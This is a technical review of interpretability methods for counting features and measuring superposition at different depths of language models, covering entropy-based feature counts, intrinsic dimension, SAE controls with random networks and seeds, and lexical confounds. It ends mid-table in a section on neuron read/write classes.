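The share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents just above firing rates of 5% and 10% spiked briefly, which Sun and colleagues attribute to variation in training. There were no such spikes at 20% or 30%. Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned at each layer by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and changed sharply in the last few layers. Subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents were almost perpendicular from layer to layer.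 The densest signals therefore seem to persist through much of the network, unlike most latents in the multi-layer SAEs, whose activity is short-lived.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. They studied only one SAE per layer, so changes in the number of dense latents between layers may partly reflect differences in L0.

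### What a firing rate implies about interference

If a layer's features are independent and point in random directions, the squared cosine between two directions averages 1/d, so the interference in any one readout has a variance of about 1/d times the summed variances of all the other features. A feature that is either off or on at strength 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is its firing rate. This variance is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 1%, so the feature that fires more often adds about 25 times as much interference variance. A feature that is always on at the same strength adds none, since a bias can subtract its constant contribution.

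If all the features are rare, their variances add up to about k, and the typical interference is √(k/d). For d = 2,304, this is 0.10 with 25 active features, 0.21 with 100 and 0.42 with 400. A layer with a higher k therefore needs better-arranged feature directions to be equally readable, or we have to tolerate more errors when reading it.

The number of features n does not appear in this formula. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, 10,000 features that fire on 1% of tokens and a million features that fire on 0.01% both give k = 100 and the same typical interference, even though the first case has 4.3 features per dimension and the second has 434. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one readout has a large error, but in Vompa's formula the required width grows only with the logarithm of n.

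In principle, the number of features, n, is the number active at once, k, divided by the average firing rate. But if k and the firing rates come from an SAE, this calculation just returns the SAE's dictionary width. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and with about a million, which would give 7 and 455 features per dimension, respectively. The entropy-based count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids this particular circularity by weighting latents by their activity.

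Rare features are the main difficulty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for SAEs, gives its features firing rates that follow a power law, as word and concept frequencies roughly do in natural text. It also notes that SAEs have trouble learning very rare features, while common ones dominate the reconstruction error. If the i-th most common feature fires on a share 1/i of tokens, a layer with 10,000 features has 9.8 active on an average token, and a layer with a million has 14.4. A hundredfold increase in the number of features, n, therefore raises the average number active, k, by less than half, which is smaller than the difference between the two L0 settings in *Qwen-Scope*.

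## Effective features in each layer of Pythia-70M

The entropy-based count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* weights each latent by its share of the total activation. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues applied it to every layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 512 dimensions.

### From activation shares to a number of features

The method needs an SAE for the layer and the layer's activations on a sample of text. For each latent, one adds up its activation over all tokens and divides by the total for all latents:

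pᵢ = (total activation of latent i) / (total activation of all latents)

The shares add up to 1, so they have an entropy H, and the other two quantities follow from it:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F = e^H

ψ = F/d

F, the effective number of features, is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the observed ones. It ranges from 1, when one latent has all the activation, to the size of the dictionary, when all the shares are equal. The superposition measure, ψ, is F divided by the number of dimensions in the layer. Suppose an SAE finds four latents in a layer with two dimensions. If each has a 0.25 share of the activation, then the entropy H is ln 4, F = 4 and ψ = 2. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then H is about 0.94, F is about 2.56 and ψ is about 1.28.

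Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species in a habitat. It belongs to a family of counts that differ in how much weight they give to rare species.

| Way of counting | Four equal shares | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Unequal case, per dimension (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every latent that ever fires | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| e^H | 4 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 1 / (sum of squared shares) | 4 | 1.92 | 0.96 |

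When the shares are unequal, the choice of formula determines whether the result is above or below 1. Bereska and colleagues choose entropy because it changes smoothly with the shares and adds up across independent sets of features. These are good reasons to use entropy to measure the diversity of activations, but Bereska and colleagues also interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, which is a much stronger claim.

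### Tests on small networks

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, and the features' firing rates varied between networks. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network's activations. A toy network's weights show how its features overlap, so they could compute reference values of ψ directly from the weights. The values of ψ from the SAEs correlated with these reference values at 0.94. An alternative measure that used the size of the weights instead of entropy did just as well on the toy networks' own weights, but on the SAEs' weights it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, when the correct values ranged from 1 to 4.

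The correlation shows that ψ orders the networks well, but not that its values are right, because a measure that always returned half the correct value would also correlate perfectly. The test also covers only up to four features per dimension, the most that 20 features in 5 dimensions allow.

A larger dictionary might always find more features. To check, the same group trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which asks whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. Their SAEs had between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, probably because the SAE was splitting single features, and at 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. So F doesn't simply reflect dictionary width if the penalty is strong enough. However, a parity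 task limits how many meaningful features a network can have. Nobody knows that limit for a language model, so it is harder to tell there whether a larger dictionary is finding new features or splitting existing ones.

F fell steadily, by up to half, as the rate of dropout (switching off random neurons during training) rose, and it fell most in narrow networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature redundantly over several neurons. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies take up capacity that other features could have used. This fits the distinction between polysemanticity and superposition, but accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

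For algorithmic tasks, they used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The program for reversing a sequence takes up 45 dimensions but has only about 12 effective features, so ψ is about 0.3. The sorting program has about 10 effective features. When they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, ψ rose towards 1 and stopped there. Further compression reduced F along with the number of dimensions, and the networks failed at the task. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks behaved the same way. A likely reason is that these tasks use their features on nearly every input, so the features aren't rare enough to share dimensions.

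This is the best evidence that F is meaningful in absolute terms, since performance broke down about where F reached the number of dimensions. But this evidence comes only from networks without superposition.

The last test concerns grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. In a small network learning to add modulo 53, F dropped sharply at that point. The local learning coefficient, another measure of a network's complexity, declined smoothly over the same period, and its correlation with F was 0.91. Any two quantities that fall during the same training run will correlate, so the timing of F's drop is more informative, although it comes from a single training run.

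### Pythia-70M, site by site

For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each, or 64 per dimension. These cover the embedding and, for each of the six layers, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. As text, they used 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and cut off each document at 512 characters.

MLP outputs had the most effective features, the residual stream had fewer, and attention outputs had the fewest. The count grew over the early layers, peaked at the MLP of layer 1 (the second of six), fell through the middle layers, rose again and fell at the end. The paper gives numbers only for the peak, and they conflict, with 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in the plot's caption.

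| Count at the MLP of layer 1 | Number | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 32,768 | 64 |
| Latents that fired on the sample | 21,000 | 41 |
| Effective features, according to the caption | 10,000 | 20 |
| Effective features, according to the text | 5,600 | 11 |

Both values of ψ are well above 4, the highest in the toy validation. The dictionary is also larger relative to the layer than in the earlier tests, where it was at most 32 times the layer's width for the toy networks and 16 times for the parity network. The shape of the profile is uncertain too, because with only six layers, the dip in the middle and the later rise each depend on one or two layers.

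Bereska and colleagues interpret the order of the sites as a sign that MLPs store knowledge while attention moves it. But the gap between the MLP and the residual stream needs a different explanation. The stream just after an MLP contains everything the MLP wrote, except for whatever cancels, so it shouldn't hold far fewer features.

F can still be lower in the residual stream if a few strong latents take a large share of the activation. Suppose 10,000 latents have equal shares, so F = 10,000. If one more latent takes 10% of the total activation, F falls to about 5,500. If it takes half, F falls to 200, and in 512 dimensions ψ drops from 20 to 0.4, although the layer has gained a feature. Dense latents could have this effect, and in Gemma 2 2B their number rises in the last two layers. A change in F between sites or depths may therefore reflect a few dominant latents rather than a change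 in the number of features.

Summing F over the layers would not give the number of features in the model either. Lawson and colleagues found that most latents of a shared dictionary are active at many depths, so a sum would count the same features several times.

### Intrinsic dimension at each depth

Bereska and colleagues compare the Pythia profile with the hump-shaped profile of intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2019. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with many dimensions.

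Most studies of language models estimate it with a method called TwoNN. For each activation vector, it takes the distance to the nearest other vector and the distance to the second nearest, and divides the larger by the smaller. If the points are spread evenly over a neighbourhood of dimension I, the share of these ratios below a value μ is

1 − μ^(−I)

The median ratio is then 2^(1/I), which is 1.41 for I = 2 and 1.035 for I = 20. In high dimensions the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the estimate depends on how close the ratios are to 1.

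Newer studies find a similar rise and fall in larger language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured six models with between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. In every model, the intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers to a peak of about 19 to 22, then fell towards the last layer. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used models with more than 3,500 dimensions and measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at the last token of 100-word Wikipedia passages. All the models had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another late in the network. The late peak in a larger Pythia model makes the second rise in Pythia-70M a little more believable, but the main peaks don't match well, since Pythia-70M's is in its second layer.

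Model width has little effect on intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 for models with widths of 768 to 4,096. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia-70M. On text from the Pile, the intrinsic dimension averaged over layers rose by only about 1.7 for each additional 1,000 dimensions of width.

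They also counted how many principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most, were needed to capture 99% of the variance. That number rose by about 810 for each additional 1,000 dimensions. The activations spread across most of the available directions but vary in only a few ways near any one point. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of their artificial sentences, the intrinsic dimension collapsed but the number of principal components rose.

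Neither measure counts features. The number of principal components cannot exceed d, so it cannot detect superposition, and Bereska and colleagues gave up on a similar approach for that reason. Intrinsic dimension is probably closer to k, the number of features active at once, than to n. If a layer had 10,000 features of varying strength that never fired together, every activation vector would lie on one of 10,000 rays from the origin. The intrinsic dimension would be 1, because only the strength can change near any vector, but F would be 10,000 if the features were equally active. With k independent features active on each token, the local dimension is k, provided the sample is large enough to contain near neighbours with the same features active.

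A layer can therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 20 and thousands of effective features. But a similar profile doesn't confirm that the number of features follows the same curve, because it fits at least as well with a rise and fall in the number of active features, as Deng and colleagues estimated for BERT.

### How much the SAE affects the count

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that F depends on the SAE, and SAEs for a larger Pythia model show how large the effect could be. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists three SAEs for the layer 4 MLP of Pythia-2.8B. They all have 196,608 latents and differ only in the penalty λ.

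| λ | Active latents per token | Latents that ever fire | Prediction loss with the SAE's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 64.5 | 84,000 | 1.982 |
| 0.00002 | 43.3 | 147,000 | 1.980 |
| 0.000035 | 20.0 | 188,000 | 1.980 |

The model's own loss was 1.970, so the three SAEs are about equally good by this test. Yet as the penalty gets stronger, the number of latents that ever fire, which is the upper limit on F, more than doubles, while the number active per token falls. The three SAEs would probably give quite different values of F for the same layer, and the prediction loss gives little reason to prefer one over another.

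*Interpretability as Compression* argues that judging SAEs only by reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries. It proposes choosing the SAE that gives the shortest complete description of the activations, which would at least provide a rule for setting the width before computing F.

The penalty also distorts the shares directly. Bereska and colleagues justify using activations by deriving that a latent's best activation equals its contribution to the reconstruction divided by λ. If this were right, doubling λ would halve every activation and leave the shares unchanged. But minimising the loss they use gives a different answer. For a latent with a direction w of length 1, where r is the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained, the best activation is

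z = w · r − λ/2

or zero if that is negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose proportionally more. If two latents at right angles have w · r equal to 1 and 0.2, their shares without a penalty are 83% and 17%, and F = 1.57. With λ = 0.2, the shares are 90% and 10%, and F = 1.38.

Even accurate activations needn't reflect how much a latent matters to the network. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs on the MLP of a small transformer that forecasts time series. On most datasets, more than 90% of the latents fired even when the dictionary had four times as many latents as the layer had neurons. But when reconstructions replaced the real activations, forecast error differed by only 0.2% on average between this dictionary and one half the layer's width. Making the ten most active latents five times stronger also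 barely changed the forecasts. Counting active latents would suggest nearly four features per neuron, though half a latent per neuron gives about the same forecast accuracy. Yıldırım did not compute F, which would be lower than the number of active latents if the shares were uneven.

### Whether F above d means interference

The claim that F neurons are enough to avoid interference relies on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns how short the encoding of a sequence of symbols can be when some symbols are more common than others. But for a linear readout to recover a feature without interference, the feature needs its own direction, however rare it is.

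A layer can therefore have ψ below 1 and still be in superposition. Bereska and colleagues give the example of 1,000 features that amount to only 50 effective ones because most of them rarely fire. In a layer with 100 dimensions, ψ would be 0.5, even though 1,000 directions must overlap in 100 dimensions. Realistic frequencies have the same effect. If a layer has 10,000 equally strong features and the i-th most common fires on a share 1/i of tokens, F is about 740. In 2,304 dimensions, that gives ψ = 0.3, while there are actually 4.3 features per dimension.

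A ψ above 1 does not prove superposition either. If a layer's activations are pure noise with no preferred direction, latents with equally long encoder vectors and the same bias have the same average activation, whichever way they point. All the shares are then equal, so F is the size of the dictionary, and an SAE as wide as those for Pythia-70M gives ψ = 64. A high F can therefore come from many distinct features or from activations with no sparse structure.

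Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks or layers measured with identically configured SAEs. This makes F less arbitrary, but SAEs with the same settings can fit different layers very differently, as they did in Gemma-2-2B. F describes only the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs, so a poor fit could lower a layer's F even if the layer doesn't hold fewer features.

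## What random networks and shared words do to the measurements

An SAE returns a dictionary of latents for any activations it receives, including those of an untrained network. Neuron overlap has a similar weakness, since two sentences may activate the same neurons only because both contain the word "bank". Three recent studies measured the size of these effects, and their controls apply to most of the measurements discussed so far.

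### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
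| Re-randomised throughout | The same noise | The same kind of noise, fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's real starting weights | The model's real starting embeddings |
| Noise control | Trained | Fresh noise each time a token occurs |

For each version, they trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 latents active on each token. They trained an SAE at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the model with a billion parameters, and every fourth layer of the largest.

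They then scored 100 latents from each SAE for interpretability. A language model described each latent from the text that activated it most, then judged whether the tokens marked in other passages fitted that description. Latents from the trained and randomised networks scored about the same in many settings, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5, the score for guessing. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower, but the gap narrowed in larger models.

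Reconstruction quality did not reliably separate trained from randomised networks either. Reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in both, and to rise in the noise control. A fall in SAE error across layers is therefore weak evidence that training made the later layers easier to describe. Researchers usually also test how much an SAE's reconstruction worsens the network's predictions, but that doesn't help here because a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

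Trained and randomised models did differ in the variety of tokens their latents respond to. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of that distribution. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. For example, a latent at layer 28 of 32 in a randomised version of the largest model responded to the word fragment "lat" wherever it occurred, while a latent at layer 8 in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

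The interpretability score probably misses this because latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe. In the randomised networks, latents with higher entropy scored lower. The trained model showed the same tendency, but some of its latents responded to many tokens and still got good descriptions. The score also changed little with the choice of SAE. In the billion-parameter model, an SAE with only 2 latents per dimension and 4 active per token reconstructed much worse than the standard one but had similar interpretability scores.

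In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the first version's results but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them. Their view is consistent with the entropy result. The paper doesn't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

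Some methods pass this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw coordinates of the residual stream without training an SAE. Its average detection scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 on trained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and between 0.60 and 0.68 on random copies. Of 175 features, none reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. The paper attributes the remaining signal in random models to similarities between input embeddings, which survive random projections.

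### Where the apparent superposition comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves it. Suppose a layer receives

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long, mostly zero list of feature values and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

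Multiplying x by W changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD but leaves the list z unchanged. An SAE that could find the features in x will often find them in Wx too. Heap and colleagues also passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network with ReLUs, and the outputs still looked like a superposition of three features.

The second explanation is that the random network adds sparse structure. To test it, they generated vectors from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, along with matched Gaussian vectors that had no sparse features. SAEs needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the first set than the second. Most of this difference disappeared after both sets passed through a random two-layer MLP, which suggests that the MLP makes its outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. Word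 vectors from GloVe, an older word-embedding method, and Gaussian vectors matched to them also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control favours the first explanation for the interpretability scores, because the scores drop to chance when the control removes only the fixed link between a token and its vector and keeps all the trained weights. The second explanation may still matter for measurements that depend only on sparsity, such as L0 at a given reconstruction error.

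Token identity alone also puts a random network into superposition. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, and even random embeddings give each one its own direction, in 512 dimensions for the smallest model and 4,096 for the largest. These directions are real features in the sense that exactly one is active at each position of the embedding layer. The largest model's SAE has 262,144 latents, enough for several per token, while the smallest model's has 32,768, which may be why the random versions catch up as models grow. Token identity can also give a random network a high effective-feature count. If the smallest model's SAE had one latent for each of the 32,768 most common tokens, and token frequencies fell as 1/rank, ψ would be about 2.9.

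### Dictionaries that stay close to their random start

A random network removes what the model learned, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and limited what the SAE could learn in three ways. The frozen-decoder SAE has random, fixed latent directions. The frozen-encoder SAE has random, fixed input weights, so training sets only the latents' thresholds and output directions. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

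They tested these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. The table gives results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for one SAE type with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a known concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

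| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matches the trained SAE on every metric. The paper's headline figures show a close match because they use the best restricted version for each metric. In the paper's significance tests, which cover three layers and several variants, the trained SAE explained more variance in all 30 comparisons. It scored higher in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

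The editing results at the two other layers are also weak evidence about the SAEs. The editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The trained SAE edited well only at layer 12, where the frozen-decoder SAE did much worse.

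Probing scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same benchmarks five times on one unchanged SAE. Two single-latent probing scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03 between trained and restricted SAEs. Interpretability scores need to differ by only 0.016, so the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real, though small. A newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five can detect differences of 0.004 and would be a better way to repeat the comparison.

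The soft-frozen version gives the strongest result, because it comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may also learn "lazily", with directions that stay close to their random starting values. After 5% of the training steps in one run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most directions had hardly moved.

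However, a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a real feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The paper's calculation that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of matching a given feature applies only to exact matches, and partial matches are easy. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. This tighter limit reduced the explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

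Partly random directions would still make the other measurements less accurate. Suppose an SAE latent has a component of 0.6 along a feature, and a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.2 with that feature. The output vector's cosine with the latent is about 0.12, so a write count that uses the latent's direction and a threshold of 0.15 would miss the neuron.

### Whether latents come back with a new seed

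Retraining an SAE from a different random start directly tests for lazy learning. If two runs each produced a latent with a component of 0.6 along the same feature and left the rest of the latent at its random start, the two latents would have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

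This is hard to reconcile with lazy learning, at least for that layer and SAE type. But it doesn't rule out lazy learning in the wider SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a larger model. Far fewer latents had matches across runs in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

Most latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Removing unstable latents also hurt reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. Yet the unstable latents of different runs covered similar subspaces. Different runs thus seem to divide the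 same region in different ways, so counting each latent there as a feature would give a number without a clear meaning.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested instead whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. In two image encoders, Li removed each latent's contribution from one layer, then separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another run, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary width. No pairs passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions.

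The zero is nearly inevitable, though. At the edited layer, Li's error for a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs cρ of at least 0.87 to pass. A random direction has almost no chance of a cosine that high with a given latent. Li's comparison therefore confirms that frozen directions are random. The rates for trained SAEs are more informative, because they show how often two latents with similar directions really do the same thing.

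### The same word in two senses

Many neuron measurements look for overlap between inputs with different meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, show that shared words produce much of it. They used sentences in which annotators had labelled the sense of each word, and chose 407 words with at least two clearly different senses. For each pair of sentences, they compared the MLP neurons' activations at the chosen word, usually by cosine. The pairs fall into four conditions:

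| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | SL: "bank" (finance) twice | PS: "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | SYN: a word and its synonym | CL: two unrelated words |

They define the lexical contribution ratio from the average overlap in each condition:

R_lex = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

A value above 0 means that sharing a word raises overlap more than sharing a meaning does. The value stayed above 0 at every layer tested in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

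R_lex is easy to misread as the share of overlap that comes from the word. If the word adds an amount L and the meaning an amount S, and the two simply add up, then

R_lex = (L − S) / (L + S)

and the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R_lex)/2. A value of 0.29 therefore means that the word contributes about 65%, not 29%. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the two effects were close to additive in all their models.

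| Model | Raw embeddings | Layer 0 | Near the middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.423 (layer 6) | 0.290 |
| BERT (12) | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.367 (layer 6) | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA (12) | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 (layer 6) | 0.542 |
| Pythia-12B (36) | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.422 (layer 20) | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B (40) | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.476 (layer 20) | 0.261 |

The ratio is lower at the last layer than at layer 0 in every model, but it doesn't fall steadily. In GPT-2 it rises from 0.418 at layer 7 to 0.462 at layer 9 before falling again. In LLaMA-2-13B it drops to 0.262 by layer 10, then nearly doubles by layer 20. In ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words instead of predicting the next one, the ratio is far higher at the last layer than in the middle layers.

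Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not just inherited from the token embeddings, because in models like GPT-2 the ratio at layer 0 exceeds that of the raw embeddings. In GPT-2 this is true only at layer 0, and the ratio has already fallen to 0.629 by layer 1. An inherited signal that fades as the model disambiguates the word would produce much the same pattern. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its representation of "bank" can't reflect whether "of the river" follows. BERT and ELECTRA use the whole sentence, and their ratios reach lower minima (0.209 and 0.250) than GPT-2's (0.290).

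The size of the ratio also depends on the words used. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 at layer 0 to 0.57 at layer 11. The ratio fell before too, but this final value is about twice as high.

### What this does to a depth profile

R_lex does not measure superposition. If unrelated features share neurons, the overlap between unrelated words (the CL condition) rises, but the ratio subtracts CL from SL. R_lex matters because a researcher looking for neurons that mix concepts will count the two senses of "bank" as different concepts.

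The error can be large. In LLaMA-2-70B, the averages over layers were 0.117 for PS, 0.076 for SYN and 0.45 for R_lex. If the effects are additive, sharing a word contributes about 0.066 to the overlap and unrelated words overlap by about 0.051. More than half of the overlap between two senses of a word would then come from the shared word.

This error can create a false trend with depth. Suppose unrelated inputs overlap by 0.05 at every layer, so crowding is constant, and half of the sentence pairs in the sample share a word. If sharing a word adds 0.30 to the overlap at the first layer and 0.10 at the last, the average overlap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A researcher could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network becomes less crowded with depth. R_lex alone can't correct this trend, because it would also fall if the effect of the shared word stayed the same and the effect of meaning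 grew. The correction requires the four averages at each layer.

Ait Hou and Hwa propose a correction that lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron responds consistently to one word. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons at layer 6 and about 10% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest neurons for each word.

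Removing the 20 directions that best capture the difference between words and their synonyms lowered GPT-2's layer-averaged R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41. The reported totals imply that most of this drop came from synonyms becoming more alike, although the printed signs of the individual changes indicate the opposite. Removing these directions should make synonyms more alike anyway, so the drop shows less about superposition than it seems to.

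SAEs don't remove the problem. In GPT-2, some of the latents active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. Their share ranged from 32% at layer 0 to 18% at layer 8 and was 29% at layer 11, so it didn't follow the fall in R_lex. A dictionary with four times as many latents gave similar figures. But not all of these latents represent words. The paper's main example, at layer 8, responded equally to both senses of 232 different words and fired on 47.5% of inputs. A latent that active can't identify a particular word, and it looks more like the dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe. So the shares are better read as upper limits on the proportion of latents that represent word forms.

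### Matching the control to the measurement

| Control | Question it answers | Measurements it suits |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on a random network | Would the result appear if the model had learned nothing? | Interpretability scores, L0, reconstruction error and ψ by layer |
| Frozen or nearly frozen SAE | Would the result appear if the SAE had learned little? | Claims about individual latents, and any measurement that uses their directions |
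| New SAE seed | Does the same latent return in another run? | Counts of latents, and comparisons of single latents between layers |
| Same word, different meaning | Do inputs overlap because they share a word? | Neuron overlap, polysemanticity scores, latents that seem to mix concepts |
| Random directions and planted writers | How many units align by chance, and how many real ones would the count miss? | Write density and read density |

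The randomisation also needs to match the measurement. Pythia models with weights re-randomised at their trained sizes resembled the trained models more closely than the same models did at initialisation, particularly in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Using the starting weights as the null could therefore make a difference in weight size look like a difference in features. For write density, the matched nulls are more useful, because re-randomising the weights gives nearly the same answer as comparing with random directions.

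Each control has to run at every layer because its result can change with depth. Most of the work needed to run the random-network control for ψ in Pythia-70M's residual stream is already done. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the trained and random versions of the model, using 32,768 latents, the same width as the SAEs behind the published ψ profile. If ψ also rose and fell across the layers of the random versions, the profile would be weak evidence of what the model learned.

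## What neurons read and write at different depths

A write count includes some neurons that also read the direction they write along. These neurons may only strengthen or weaken a feature already in the residual stream. To find them, Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B.

### Three vectors and six classes

A gated neuron adds Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out to the stream. Suppose the gate is open (the Swish factor is positive) and the stream contains a direction r at strength s. If w_in and w_out both point along r, the neuron pushes s further from zero, whether s is positive or negative. If w_in points along r and w_out along −r, the neuron pushes s back towards zero. Gerstner and Schütze call the first behaviour enrichment and the second depletion, and distinguish them by the cosine between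 w_in and w_out.

They also compute the cosine between w_gate and w_out. Only its absolute value matters, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips its sign without changing what the neuron does. A cutoff of 0.5 for both cosines gives six classes. The shares below come from their counts for OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
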